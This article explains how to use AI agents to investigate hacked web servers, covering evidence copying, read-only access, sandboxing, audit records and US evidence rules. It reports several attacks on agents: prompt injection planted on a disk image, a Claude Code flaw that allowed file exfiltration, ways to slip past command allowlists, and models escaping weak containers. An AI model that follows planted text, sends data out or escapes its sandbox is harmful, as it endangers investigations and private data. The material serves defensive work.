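# Using AI agents to investigate compromised web servers: isolation, read-only access, approved changes and the limits of their conclusions

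## What an intruder leaves on a web server, and what an agent is asked to find

When someone breaks into a web server, the owner has to learn how the intruder got in, what the intruder left behind and what must change before the site is safe to use again. Hosting companies, security firms and site owners have long done this by hand, with search commands, log files and malware scanners. Since 2025 they have increasingly given parts of the work to AI agents, which are language models that choose commands, read the results and decide what to do next. An agent can explain an unfamiliar script in seconds and trace an intrusion through thousands of files. It can also misread the script, damage the evidence or follow instructions that the intruder planted in a file, so much of the work is limiting what the agent can access or change and checking what it reports.

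### From a web request to lasting access

A web server is a computer running a program, such as Apache or nginx, that answers requests from browsers. Some requests are for a plain file, such as a photograph, which the program sends back unchanged. Others name a script, and the program hands these to an interpreter, very often the one for the language PHP. The interpreter runs the script, which reads other files, fetches products or articles from a database and assembles a page. Requests can also carry data to the server, such as a search term in the address, a cookie (a short text that the browser returns on each visit), or a form or uploaded file in the body of a POST request, the kind that submits data.

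The interpreter can usually read the site's configuration file, which holds the database password, and can often write new files into the site's folders. An intruder who gets it to run even one line of their own code therefore has the same access as the site.

The entry point is the weakness or stolen credential that first let the intruder in. It can be as simple as a weak password. Check Point Research (2026) described GoBruteforcer, a network of hijacked machines that guesses passwords for file-transfer and database services. It estimated that more than 50,000 internet-facing servers may be vulnerable, partly because many people had copied AI-generated server set-ups with the same common usernames and weak defaults.

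An entry point can close without warning, such as when the owner installs an update, so intruders add a persistence mechanism, meaning anything that keeps or restores their access after a restart or a cleanup. On a web server this is often a webshell, a planted script that lets the intruder run commands through ordinary web requests. MITRE's *Server Software Component* (2019), an entry in a widely used catalogue of attack techniques, lists webshells under persistence for this reason. In GoBruteforcer attacks, the webshell is followed by a downloader and a bot that takes orders over IRC, an old chat protocol. The machine from which the intruder sends such orders is called a command-and-control server. Its address is an indicator of compromise, a trace that an investigator can search for on other machines. Other indicators include the hash of a planted file (a short fingerprint computed from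 its contents) and the name of a rogue account.

Microsoft (2026) described a case in which an intruder gained access to a customer's account at a hosting company. The intruder used the ordinary control panel to register a cron job, a scheduled task on Linux. Each time the job ran, it rebuilt a PHP loader in a folder open to the web, so a deleted loader came back at the next run. The job also set restrictive permissions on the file, which made it harder to change or remove. The loader did nothing during normal traffic because its hidden part ran only when a request carried particular cookie values.

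Such scripts are also obfuscated, meaning rewritten so that they still run but their purpose is hard to make out. One loader that Microsoft examined built the names of sensitive PHP functions character by character while it ran, so a search of the file for those names would have found nothing.

### A shop with three implants

An invented example shows what an investigator is up against. A small shop has 20,000 PHP files on its server and keeps its products, orders and page texts in a database. An intruder has left three implants:

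- a webshell, uploaded into the folder for product photographs;
- a script tag in the database, inside the text of the page footer, which makes every visitor's browser load and run code from another machine;
- a scheduled task that looks for the webshell every ten minutes and writes it again if it has gone.

If the owner deletes the webshell, it will return within ten minutes. Reinstalling all 20,000 files from clean packages will not help the customers either, because the script tag is in the database. ICDSoft's *Investigating and cleaning up a WordPress installation after a hacking incident*, a hosting company's guide, recommends reinstallation as the fastest and most effective remedy for most WordPress sites. It also notes that most of a WordPress site is in its database, which sometimes needs cleaning too and is harder to secure.

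The investigation has to answer five questions:

1. Is the server compromised? The first hint may come from a customer, a scanner or an outsider. In July 2026 Shadowserver, a nonprofit that warns network owners about compromised machines, circulated reports of possible webshells.
2. How did the intruder get in? If the shop's upload form accepts scripts disguised as photographs, the next intruder can use it too.
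3. Since when? The date decides which backups predate the break-in.
4. What did the intruder touch? This covers changed files, and also orders, passwords and card details that the intruder may have read without changing anything.
5. What must change? The answer includes the implants, the entry point and every credential within the intruder's reach.

A mistake in one answer leads to mistakes in the others. If the investigator dates the break-in to the newest copy of the webshell, a backup from the week before that date will look clean but may contain all three implants.

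### How an agent works, and how a signature scanner works

A language model by itself only produces text. To investigate anything, it needs a harness, the program that runs its commands, sets its permissions and records what it did. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents in security, likewise treats the model as a core component of an agent, not the whole agent. The model writes a command, the harness runs it if the permissions allow and returns the output, and the model uses that output to write the next command.

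In the shop, an agent might begin by listing PHP files in the photograph folder, where there should be none. It finds one, reads it and works out that the script decodes a cookie and runs the result. It first hypothesizes that the intruder sent the file through the upload form. The file last changed at 03:10:00, so the agent searches the access log, the server's record of requests, for that minute and finds no upload. Something on the server itself may have written the file, so the agent lists the scheduled tasks. One of them runs every ten minutes and contains an encoded copy of the webshell. The owner had deleted the file at 03:04, which suggests that the task restored it at 03:10. The original upload must be earlier in the logs, so the agent searches there next.

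Human investigators can also trace a suspicious file by matching its timestamps to the server's log. In an example from ICDSoft, the investigator noticed two oddly named PHP files in a WordPress folder. Their contents were dated February 2018, but the server had recorded a later change to the files or their attributes in August. The investigator searched the log around the earlier of the two August times, 19:41:46. Two seconds before that time, someone had sent a POST request to a plugin's image-upload function. A second after that request, another POST request went to a file in the plugin's temporary folder. The sequence fits an upload followed by a request that ran the uploaded file. ICDSoft warns that the first search seldom finds the entry point, because one malicious file may have come from another, so the investigator may have to search several times. Repeating the search is tedious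 for a person, but an agent can do it quickly.

A signature scanner compares each file with a list of known malicious patterns and reports the matches. It is fast and cheap to run, it gives the same answer every time, and instructions planted in a file have no effect on it. But the loader Microsoft described was built to leave few patterns to match, and ICDSoft's guide says automated scanners do not work well enough on obfuscated PHP. A match also gives little more than a file name and a label. In the shop, a scanner might flag the webshell every time it reappeared without leading anyone to the scheduled task, and a scanner that reads only files would miss the footer text.

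Putting 20,000 files through a language model takes time and money, so an agent usually narrows them down with ordinary search commands and reads a selection, which may differ from one run to the next. It makes sense to run the scanner first and give its matches to the agent as leads. Only tests on servers with known implants can show how often an agent overlooks one.

### The order of response

*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), also known as SP 800-61 revision 3, is the current guidance from NIST, the US standards institute. It prescribes no fixed sequence and tells organisations to use whichever model suits them, but the activities it describes usually follow this order: contain, preserve, analyse, remove, recover, verify. Containment here means stopping the intruder's access and the harm to visitors.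 Preservation comes before removal because deleting an implant also destroys its timestamps and contents, so investigators work on a hashed copy of the evidence where they can.

| Step | In the shop | Where an agent can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Contain | Close the checkout and block the intruder's access | It can suggest what to block; a person decides |
| Preserve | Copy the disk, database and logs | Ordinary copying tools do this, before the agent starts |
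| Analyse | Find the implants, the entry point and the dates | This is its main work: reading, searching and decoding |
| Remove | Delete the scheduled task, the webshell and the script tag; close the entry point | It can draft the exact changes for a person to approve |
| Recover | Reinstall clean files, change passwords and reopen | It can search backups for the indicators already found |
| Verify | Check the restored shop before and after it reopens | It can repeat the earlier searches and compare the results |

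The order within a step matters too. Whoever removes the shop's webshell before the scheduled task will have to remove it twice.

Nelson and colleagues suggest that organisations consider automating some containment and removal, but recommend that human handlers also be able to choose those actions themselves. They call for a record of every action during an investigation, with its integrity protected. For an agent, the harness can keep that record. Nelson and colleagues also acknowledge that gathering evidence can conflict with containment. Watching an intruder for longer may produce better evidence, but it delays containment and may let the intruder reach other systems. If the search for persistence mechanisms is superficial, the incident may continue on machines that nobody examined.

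### PHP2Shell and the shortage of time

In October 2026, many server owners faced the first of these steps at once because of a pair of flaws called PHP2Shell. IBTimes UK's *Hackers Launch Millions of Attacks as Critical PHP Flaws Threaten Websites Worldwide* explained that the flaws were in PHP itself, so updating a site's own code didn't help. Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026) describes the cause. When a PHP process runs out of memory, it abandons its current work and jumps to its clean-up code. If it was halfway through building a data structure, the clean-up code treats the leftover bytes as a complete structure. An attacker can send a carefully composed request that uses those bytes to run code on the server without logging in.

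On 17 October, Amazon's decoy servers recorded an attempt to use the flaws, according to Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026). Technical details leaked on 20 October, and the PHP team released emergency fixes on 21 October, a day earlier than planned. TechRadar's *Chinese hackers build PHP2SHELL exploit, use it to root 25 servers* (2026) reports that Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, was seeing hundreds of thousands of attempts within two hours of disclosure.

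On 26 October Dream Research, part of the security firm Dream, reported 25 breached servers in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. Tom's Guide's *Hackers breached 25 servers, including U.S. government-linked systems* identifies them as 24 firewalls and one internal management server, which the attackers reached after scanning about 19,000 firewalls and selecting 240. The firewalls ran PHP behind their management pages. The attackers used PHP2Shell to get a limited account there, then used Fragnesia, a flaw in the Linux kernel, to gain full control. The whole chain could take less than 15 minutes. They then installed a small PHP webshell on 22 of the 24 firewalls, according to TecnoAndroid's *Palo Alto Networks, PHP2Shell prende il controllo di 25 firewall*.

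The investigators used AI too. Cybernews' *China-linked hackers exploit PHP2Shell to breach US government network* says that Dream uncovered the intrusion on 25 October, the day before its report, and used an in-house AI research system called Hero to reconstruct the operation from the attackers' logs, tools and about 40 scripts. That was quick, but there is no manual investigation to compare it with.

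Later reports confirmed Dream's account but gave less support to the fear of mass break-ins. Palo Alto Networks, which makes the firewalls, verified the findings on 29 October and estimated that roughly 0.02% of its customers' devices were exposed and affected, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Palo Alto Fixes Fragnesia Kernel Bug Chained With PHP2Shell in Firewall Attacks*. A day later, *PHP2Shell Attacks Root Palo Alto Firewalls but Fail Against WordPress* (Arghire, 2026) reported that no WordPress site had been compromised. ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* reported millions of attempts but only a handful of confirmed break-ins by mid-November. The attack depends on the memory layout of the exact PHP build. Attackers could work out that layout in advance for the firewalls, but even there only about one attempt in ten succeeded. In December, Irei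 (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the response had been an overreaction.

The number of vulnerable servers is a poor guide to the number of compromised ones. About 29 million of the 46 million servers counted by Censys, a company that scans the internet, were still vulnerable in early November, according to @IT's *PHPの重大欠陥「PHP2Shell」 4600万台中2900万台がいまだに脆弱* (2026). Censys relied on the version numbers that servers report, which can mislead because Linux distributions often add a fix without changing the number. Even after the October fixes, a further flaw could let attackers run code by a similar route, Arghire (2026) reported on 23 November in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path*.

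For an individual owner, the harder problem was the time before the fix. Someone who patched on 22 October had been exposed for five days since the first recorded attempt, and a patch does not remove an intruder who is already inside. The intruder may also have left nothing on the disk. Infosecurity Magazine's *Patching PHP2Shell Was the Easy Part* points out that one variant of the attack used no webshell, but read passwords and keys from PHP's memory and returned them to the attacker in a cookie. An agent could search all 20,000 of the shop's files correctly and still be unable to rule out that theft. It is therefore prudent to replace an exposed server's passwords and keys and end all open sessions, even if the search finds nothing.

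## Copying the evidence and giving the agent read-only access

An agent that investigates a running server also changes it. When the agent opens a file, Linux may update the file's access time, which records when it was last read. In the shop, the webshell's access time could hint at when the intruder last used it, and an agent that searches the photograph folder for suspicious code may overwrite that hint. Logging in adds a line to the login records. In an interactive session, the agent's commands also go into the shell history, which has limited length, so they may displace the intruder's own commands. Reading thousands of files replaces the contents of the server's caches, and any temporary file the agent writes may overwrite what remains of a deleted file. Restarting the server erases everything in memory.

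An agent does this damage faster than a person does. SANS Institute's *SANS Names the Five Winners of Find Evil!* (2026), the results of a competition for forensic agents, describes an agent that made 773 tool calls in one investigation of 11 machines. It is therefore safer to copy the evidence first and let the agent work only on the copy.

The classic guide to such copying is *Guidelines for Evidence Collection and Archiving* (Brezinski and Killalea, 2002), published as RFC 3227, a best-practice document from the body that sets internet standards. It puts collection before analysis and warns against shutting a machine down until collection is complete, partly because the intruder may have altered the shutdown scripts to destroy evidence. Disconnecting the network can also destroy evidence, since some malware wipes its traces when it loses its connection. The shop's owner can still close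 the checkout straight away, because that does not disconnect the server.

Brezinski and Killalea also advise against trusting the server's own programs. An intruder may have replaced the command that lists running processes with a version that leaves some out. Investigators bring their own tools on read-only media, but even these can give incomplete results if the intruder has altered the kernel, the core of the operating system.

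### The order of volatility

Some evidence lasts for years and some for less than a second, so Brezinski and Killalea recommend starting with whatever will disappear soonest, a sequence they call the order of volatility.

| Order | Evidence | What it might show in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Processor registers and cache | Very little, because ordinary tools cannot capture them in time |
| 2 | Network tables, process list, kernel statistics, memory | A running bot, its connection to a command-and-control server, decoded scripts, keys |
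| 3 | Temporary file systems | Scripts that the intruder ran from a folder held in memory |
| 4 | Disk | The webshell, the scheduled task, the database files, local logs |
| 5 | Logs and monitoring data on other machines | Requests that the intruder has since deleted from the local log |
| 6 | Physical configuration and network layout | Other machines that the intruder could reach from the shop |
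| 7 | Archival media | Old backups, which help to date the break-in |

A disk copy misses most of the data in the first three rows of the table. Linux lets a program keep running after its file is deleted, so an intruder can start a bot, delete its file and leave no ordinary file for a disk search to find. The process list would still show the bot, and a copy of memory would contain its code. Memory is also the only place on the server to look for direct traces of the PHP2Shell variant that planted no webshell, though the chance of finding them is small because PHP soon reuses the same memory for other requests.

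### Collecting the shop's evidence

Brezinski and Killalea recommend a procedure that leaves as few decisions as possible to the person carrying it out. This favours a fixed, tested script over an agent, which decides each step as it goes. If the shop runs on a rented virtual server, the collection could go like this:

1. **Clock.** The investigator compares the server's clock with UTC, the international reference time, and writes down the difference. Without it, a request in the server's log may not line up with the same request in someone else's log.
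2. **Memory and process list.** A capture tool copies the memory to another machine, because writing it to the shop's own disk would overwrite deleted files. The investigator then saves the lists of processes, network connections and logged-in users. The tool itself takes up some memory, so it slightly alters what it copies. Some hosting companies can save a virtual server's memory from outside, which avoids this.
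3. **Disk snapshot.** The hosting company's control panel can usually freeze the state of the whole disk at one moment. The investigator makes a bit-level copy of it, which can include free space where parts of deleted files survive.
4. **Database dump.** The snapshot already contains the database's files, but a dump, which is an export as text, is easier to search. The usual export tool for MySQL omits stored routines and scheduled events unless the investigator asks for them, and an intruder can hide code in both.
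5. **Web, login and system logs.** These are also in the snapshot. Servers routinely delete old logs, though, so the investigator looks in the backups for earlier ones and turns off the deletion once the snapshot is safe.
6. **Logs held elsewhere.** The hosting company may have records of control-panel logins, and a filtering service may have its own list of requests. An intruder who controls only the shop cannot edit either. Their owners delete them on their own schedules, so the investigator should ask for them on the first day.

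Investigators can easily neglect the database. In a 2026 account on anchor.host, the operator of a WordPress hosting company described cleaning an online shop that had a card skimmer, a script that copies customers' card details. A second audit eleven days later found nothing, but about a month after that the owner noticed the same skimmer in a plugin's footer settings. Both audits had covered only files, and WordPress stores those settings in the database. The skimmer had run for 92 days, during which 332 customers placed 388 orders.

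On shared hosting, where many customers use one server, the owner cannot get a disk image, a copy of the memory or the system logs, because they would contain other customers' data. The owner can download the site's files, export the database and save whatever access logs the control panel offers. The hosting company can take a snapshot for its own use, and the owner should ask it to do so and to keep the logs.

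Ordinary downloading also loses dates. A file's modification time can survive the transfer, but its creation time and the server's record of when the file or its attributes last changed do not. In ICDSoft's example, that last-change record exposed the upload. The operator at anchor.host found malicious files with modification times forged to 2020, and wrote a script that looks for files with modification times earlier than their creation times. Unpacking an archive can produce the same mismatch, so a match is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove forgery. An owner with command-line access can save a list of all these dates before downloading anything, since listing them does not open the files.

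### What a hash proves

Once each item is complete, the investigator computes its SHA-256 value, a hash of 64 hexadecimal digits, and enters it in a manifest. The shop's might look like this, with the values shortened:

```
Shop server, 3 November 2026. Collected by R. Lind.
Server clock 4 seconds behind UTC.

SHA-256       Bytes            Finished (UTC)   File
4be1...90c7    8,589,934,592   09:14:22         memory.raw
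c03a...17fe           48,211   09:16:05         processes.txt
91d7...b2a4   85,899,345,920   10:02:47         disk.img
0f5c...6e38      412,906,113   10:09:30         database.sql
e882...41d9      96,440,871   10:15:12         logs.tar
```

Changing a single bit of `disk.img` would give a completely different SHA-256 value. If Lind computes the hash again in March and gets the same value, investigators will treat the match as proof that the file has the same contents as in November, because two different files are so unlikely to share a value. Brezinski and Killalea's list of tools includes a program for SHA-1, an older hash, but in 2017 researchers produced two different files with the same SHA-1 value, so SHA-1 is no longer a safe choice.

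A matching hash doesn't show that the copy was accurate, that the collection was complete or that the contents are harmless. If an altered kernel hid a process from `processes.txt`, the hash will still match even though the list is false. Anyone who can replace both the file and the manifest can also make them match, so Lind should sign the manifest and store it away from the evidence.

Brezinski and Killalea recommend making a second copy for analysis, because analysis tends to alter access times. The shop would then have two copies of the evidence with the same hash: a master that nobody works on and a working copy for the agent.

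Hashes can also reduce the number of files that need to be read. The investigator can compare the shop's 20,000 files with the official packages of the same software and set the matches aside. The operator at anchor.host first relied on version numbers, but switched to SHA-256 after finding sites whose files differed although the version was the same. In a typical scan of the company's sites, 60 to 70% of plugins and themes were duplicates that needed no second audit. But a matching file is safe only if the official one is. On 13 sites the company found a plugin whose own author had added code that loaded an outside script on every page, and comparing it with the author's package would not have revealed that code.

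### Five ways to keep an agent from writing

The agent now needs to read the working copy without changing it. The table compares five ways to arrange this.

| Method | What enforces it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction in the prompt | Only the model's own compliance | The model misreads it, loses track of it or follows other text instead |
| A tool allowlist | The harness | An allowed command has an option that writes or runs something |
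| An unprivileged account | The operating system | Someone set file permissions too loosely, or the kernel has a flaw |
| A read-only mount | The operating system | The file system repairs itself, or the agent has the right to remount it |
| A database account limited to SELECT | The database server | The account has further rights that nobody noticed |

An instruction such as "do not change any files" makes changes less likely. Tests can measure how often a model obeys it, but they can't guarantee that it always will. The other methods work even when the model chooses the wrong command, because a separate program blocks the command. Anthropic makes the same distinction in the documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, which explains that the harness enforces permission rules, while instructions only influence what the model attempts.

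A check outside the model can still miss harmful commands, especially if it inspects only their text. Claude Code treats a fixed set of commands as read-only and normally runs them without asking. One of them, `find`, lists files, but it deletes them with the option `-delete` and runs another program on each one with `-exec`. `sort` can write its result over an existing file, and `sed`, which usually prints altered text, can edit a file in place. Claude Code therefore checks for such options and asks for approval. It also asks when one of these commands contains an unquoted asterisk, because the shell replaces the asterisk with the names of the files in the folder. An intruder who has named a file `-delete` might thereby add that option to a command that looks harmless.

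Some commands that read files also run code. For example, `git`, a tool that tracks versions of files, can start hooks, which are scripts stored with the project. On a compromised server, the intruder may have written these scripts. Claude Code asks for permission before it changes to another folder and runs `git` there.

Blocking particular commands is no more reliable. A rule against `git push` does not match the equivalent `git -C . push`. Anthropic warns that such rules are not a security boundary and recommends a sandbox, in which the operating system limits what commands can reach, however they are worded. The checks can also contain mistakes. OSV's *GHSA-7mv8-j34q-vp7q* (2025), an entry in a database of software flaws, describes an error in how Claude Code interpreted `sed` commands that let a command pass the read-only check and write to any file. Anthropic has since fixed the error.

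Investigators can give the agent only narrow tools, such as "read this file" or "search this log between two times", instead of a shell. The winning entries in the SANS competition took roughly this approach. Judges tried to make the agents alter the evidence, for instance with file names that led outside the permitted folder or with commands hidden in a tool's input. Almost all of the 123 entries that reached judging blocked these attempts, which SANS Institute attributes to protections in code rather than instructions. One winner, Protocol SIFT++, refused all 14 destructive attempts, and the hash of the evidence stayed the same. The results are encouraging, but they come from the organiser's own account, which does not break down the entries that failed. Another winning team found and fixed two flaws in its safeguards during development.

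The same design suits a first look at a live server, before anyone knows whether a full copy is worth making. In *How to triage a suspected WebShell without giving AI a shell*, Zhao proposes that the model request fixed checks of recent files, processes, connections and logs instead of writing its own commands. Zhao maintains a tool that works this way. The checks still leave some traces on the server, but the investigator can know in advance what those traces will be.

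The operating system offers firmer protection because it checks each attempt to write, whatever command caused it. An unprivileged account can change only what the file permissions allow. If the account cannot read protected logs, the investigator has to grant it read access to them on the working copy. This protection depends on a sound kernel, and the firewalls breached through PHP2Shell and Fragnesia did not have one.

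A read-only mount stops users from writing to any part of a file system, but the file system itself may still write to the disk, for example to replay its journal, as Linux developer Chinner (2024) explained in *Modification of block device by R/O mount*, a reply to a user's question. The journal is a list of recent changes that lets a disk recover after a crash. A snapshot of a running server looks like a disk after a crash, so mounting the shop's `disk.img` could change its hash before the agent reads any files. The investigator can prevent this by also making the underlying device read-only and telling the file system not to replay the journal. This may leave some recent files inconsistent. If those files matter, the investigator can replay the journal on a spare copy and note why its hash differs.

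The investigator loads the database dump into a separate database server and creates an account that can only run SELECT, the command that retrieves data. In MySQL, a SELECT can also write its results to a file on the server if the account has the FILE right. If the account has the right to execute stored functions, a SELECT can also call one that changes data, and the intruder may have planted such a function. The account should therefore have neither right.

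These methods work best together because each restricts different kinds of access. According to a University of Vermont guide, Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers shell commands but not its separate file-reading tool, which permission rules control. In the shop's case, the agent could run in an unprivileged account, with the working copy mounted read-only and a separate folder for its notes. Hashing `disk.img` again after the session would show whether it had changed.

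### What read-only access does not prevent

The agent can still read everything on the copy, including the database password, the customers' addresses and any card details the shop stored. Whatever it reads enters the model's input, so if an outside company hosts the model, that company receives the data.

An agent with read-only access may also be able to send data elsewhere, since a web request changes nothing on the disk. The National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2025-55284 Detail* describes an early version of Claude Code whose list of "safe" commands was too broad. An attacker who could get text into the model's input could have it read a file and send the contents over the network without the user's confirmation. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 1.0.4. Preventing such transfers in general requires isolating the agent's network.

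An agent with read-only access can still reach wrong conclusions. During a judge's test, Protocol SIFT++ withdrew its earlier finding of a rootkit, a program that hides an intruder's presence, because it had misread a harmless feature of the data. Checking that the evidence's hash was unchanged would not have exposed this error.

### Keeping a record that others can check

Brezinski and Killalea advise investigators to prepare to testify, perhaps years later, about every action they took and when. They recommend keeping dated notes and an automatic transcript, stored away from the evidence, and using methods that independent experts can reproduce.

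Reproduction is harder with an agent. The same prompt may lead to different commands on another day, and the provider may have withdrawn the model by the time of a trial. The record therefore has to let someone check the findings without running the model again. For the shop it would contain:

- the name and exact version of the model and the harness, with their settings and permissions;
- every prompt, including the standing instructions that the harness adds;
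- every command or tool call, with its time, its full output and any refusal;
- the hashes of the evidence before and after each session;
- each human decision, such as approving a command or rejecting a finding, with the person's name and reasons.

If the agent reports that the scheduled task restored the webshell at 03:10, a reviewer can look up the command behind this finding, run it on another copy and compare the output. Zhao recommends storing the observations separately from the agent's summary so that a reviewer can reject the summary and keep the evidence. SANS Institute reports that the winning agents' harnesses accepted a finding only if it pointed to a real file or log entry. This rules out invented evidence, but the agent can still misinterpret a real file.

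The harness should write this record where the agent cannot edit it. The SANS winners also used a SHA-256 chain, in which each entry includes the hash of the previous entry, so a later change to one line breaks every link after it. Someone who can rewrite the whole chain can still hide a change unless a copy of the latest hash is stored elsewhere. The record will contain any password the agent printed, so it needs the same protection as the evidence.

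Chain of custody is the part of the record that tracks the evidence itself. Brezinski and Killalea ask for a record of who found and collected each item, where and when; who handled or examined it; who held it, for how long and how they stored it; and how each transfer took place. Lind would note that `disk.img` went into a locked store at 11:30 on 3 November, and that a colleague signed out the working copy the next morning. An agent cannot sign for evidence or testify, so the entry should name the person who ran it. Sending the files to a hosted model is also a transfer and belongs in the record.

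### Proposed Rule 707

Most compromised shops never become court cases. If one reaches a US federal court and an expert witness relies on an agent, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires the expert's methods to be reliable. The rules are less clear when there is no expert. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026) reproduces the abstract of an article by the law professor Jeffrey Bellin, who notes that no rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the culprit. A shop owner who offered a printout of an agent's report as evidence would raise the same problem.

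Proposed Rule 707 was meant to close this gap. The committee responsible for the evidence rules voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish a draft for public comment, which ran from August 2025 to February 2026, according to the National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. One objection was that the term "machine-generated" might also cover location data and surveillance footage, which courts routinely admit. Another was the cost of technical experts, which would burden poorer litigants most.

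The committee revised the draft in May 2026 but did not send it forward. The new text, published in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026), covers only products of artificial intelligence that would count as expert testimony if a witness presented them. The side offering such evidence would have to show that it rests on sufficient facts and on reliable methods that were reliably applied. That side would ordinarily need an expert to show this, although in exceptional circumstances a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. Under the accompanying note, courts would consider which records the system keeps, what it deletes and whether others can reproduce or audit the output.

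The draft has made little progress since. In June the committee's parent body sent it back for further study. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reported that invited experts at a hearing on 15 October struggled to separate "AI-generated" conclusions from ordinary uses of software. Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026) reported that by November officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) had already estimated in May that no version could take effect for more than three years.

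For now, an investigator in the United States who expects a trial should plan for Rule 702, which in practice means that a qualified person has to check the agent's findings against the files and logs and be ready to explain them under cross-examination. That person's prompts may become part of the case. Baker Botts notes that only a handful of courts have decided how much of an expert's exchange with an AI system can enter the record.

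## Isolating the analysis from the malware and from the agent

Working on a copy of the evidence protects the live server, but the copy still contains working malware and private data, and the agent examining it can still run commands. The investigator therefore isolates the analysis by sealing its environment so that neither the malware nor the agent can reach anything outside it. Isolation has to stop three things, and each requires a different control.

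| What isolation must stop | How it could happen with the shop's files | Main control |
|---|---|---|
| Malware running and spreading | The agent runs a copied script to see what it does, and the script attacks other machines | A separate machine, usually a virtual one, that the investigator deletes afterwards |
| The agent acting beyond its task | The agent writes to the investigator's own folders or logs in to the live shop | A harness with few tools, which runs every command on the separate machine |
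| Data leaving | A script or a command sends the customers' addresses to an outside server | No network connection for the machine that holds the evidence |

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) makes a similar division in *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, which separately restricts an agent's tools, its access to the host (the computer running the sealed environment) and its access to the network.

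These controls have to work whatever the model does. Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence*, planted text on a disk image and gave an agent web access. The agent read the text and sent a request to the address it contained, which in a real case could have alerted the suspect to the investigation. The model had considered that the text might be an attack but complied anyway. Blocking network access would have stopped the request. The result comes from a single run with a small model, and larger models complied with such texts less often.

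### A container, a virtual machine or a separate computer

Every program depends on the kernel to open files, start other programs and use the network. A container is a group of programs that run on the host's kernel but see only part of the host's files, processes and network. A virtual machine has its own kernel and runs on hardware simulated by a program called a hypervisor. Cylab's *Containers & Sandboxes through Linux Lenses* warns that people often mistake a container for a small virtual machine. Plain Docker, the best-known container software, does not usually count as a security boundary when it runs directly on the host.

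| Environment | What it shares with the host | Time to reset | How malware could get out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container | The kernel and the hardware | Seconds | A kernel flaw, or a careless setting such as a writable host folder |
| Virtual machine | The hardware, through the hypervisor | Seconds or minutes, from a snapshot | A flaw in the hypervisor or in the host's kernel |
| Separate physical computer | Nothing, if it has no network connection | Up to several hours, by rewriting the disk | A USB stick, or a cable that someone plugs in |

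Copy Fail, a Linux flaw disclosed in April 2026, shows the danger of a shared kernel. According to the University of Toronto's *“Copy Fail” Linux kernel LPE and container escape* (2026), the flaw dated from 2017 and let an ordinary user write four chosen bytes into the page cache, where the kernel keeps recently used files in memory. All containers on a host share that cache, so a program in one container could alter a file that another container or the host was using. A second set of flaws, Dirty Frag, also allowed writing to the page cache. The University of Cologne's *Vulnerabilities CVE-2026-43284 ("Dirty Frag"), and CVE-2026-43500 ("Copy Fail 2"), and CVE-2026-46300* (2026) reported that most Linux distributions still had no official patch on 8 May. According to InfoQ (2026), isolation without a separate kernel did not block either exploit. InfoQ also passed on advice to run untrusted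 code in a lightweight virtual machine such as Firecracker, or under gVisor, a program that stands in for the kernel.

The agent itself might also escape its sandbox. In *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026) put models in containers with known weaknesses, and the strongest model, Claude Mythos Preview, escaped at least once in every task. The tests did not measure how often a model would escape from a patched and carefully configured container. Marchand and colleagues still advise developers to treat plain Docker as insufficient by default. They cite the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which recommends a hypervisor as the minimum, with a container inside it for further restrictions.

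A container without a network is reasonable for reading the shop's scripts as text. Its isolation is too weak for malware that the investigator intends to run, or for files that the agent might run by mistake. A webshell can work without a kernel exploit, but the attacks with Fragnesia suggest that the disk of a compromised server may also contain such an exploit.

Virtual machines have had serious flaws too. PwnEscape, which a researcher disclosed in October 2026, allowed a program in a virtual machine to attack the host by sending malformed network packets. Cybernews' *Critical Linux kernel vulnerability leads to full KVM escape* traces the flaw to the handling of checksums, numbers that reveal transmission errors. Virtual machines often leave the host's kernel to calculate a packet's checksum and specify where to write it. The kernel did not check that location properly, so an attacker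 could make it overwrite another part of the packet and then leak the host's memory.

iTnews' *Researchers turn PwnEscape Linux flaw into Firecracker breakout* describes a full takeover of a host, although the researcher had run Firecracker without the restrictions that normally surround it. The remedy is to patch the host's kernel and restart, since no change inside the virtual machine helps. Januscape, an escape flaw disclosed in July, required administrator rights inside the virtual machine and a host that allowed virtual machines to run further virtual machines, according to the University of Michigan's *Januscape Linux flaw*.

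These cases suggest keeping the host patched, leaving nested virtualization off and, where possible, giving the sealed machine no network card. The harness can then send commands through the hypervisor. A private network between virtual machines may not remove a path like PwnEscape's, because the host's kernel may still carry the packets.

A separate physical computer avoids escape flaws of this kind, but it takes longer to reset and is hard to provide for many cases at once. It can also be more realistic, which is useful because malware authors try to detect analysis environments and suppress malicious behaviour there, as *A Large Language Model Approach to Generating Bypass Rules for Malware Evasion* (2026) notes. An older paper, *Container-based Sandboxes for Malware Analysis*, explored containers as an alternative to virtual machines, which can be detected by how their hardware differs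 from physical hardware. Such detection matters less for web servers because many are virtual machines already. The shop's rented server was one, so a webshell that did not run on virtual machines would have failed there.

### Connecting the model but not the samples

Most investigators use a model hosted by a provider, because few can run one of similar ability themselves. The harness therefore needs internet access to reach the provider, but the samples must have no network connection. Lenny Zeltser, who created the malware-analysis toolkit REMnux, writes in *Designing a Malware Analysis Lab With REMnux* that the most important decisions are where the agent runs and what it may reach.

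The simplest arrangement puts the harness and the samples on the same virtual machine. The security company G DATA (2026) tested several models this way and had to give the machine an internet connection. Any malware that runs there can try to use the same connection and may be able to read the key the harness uses to log in to the provider.

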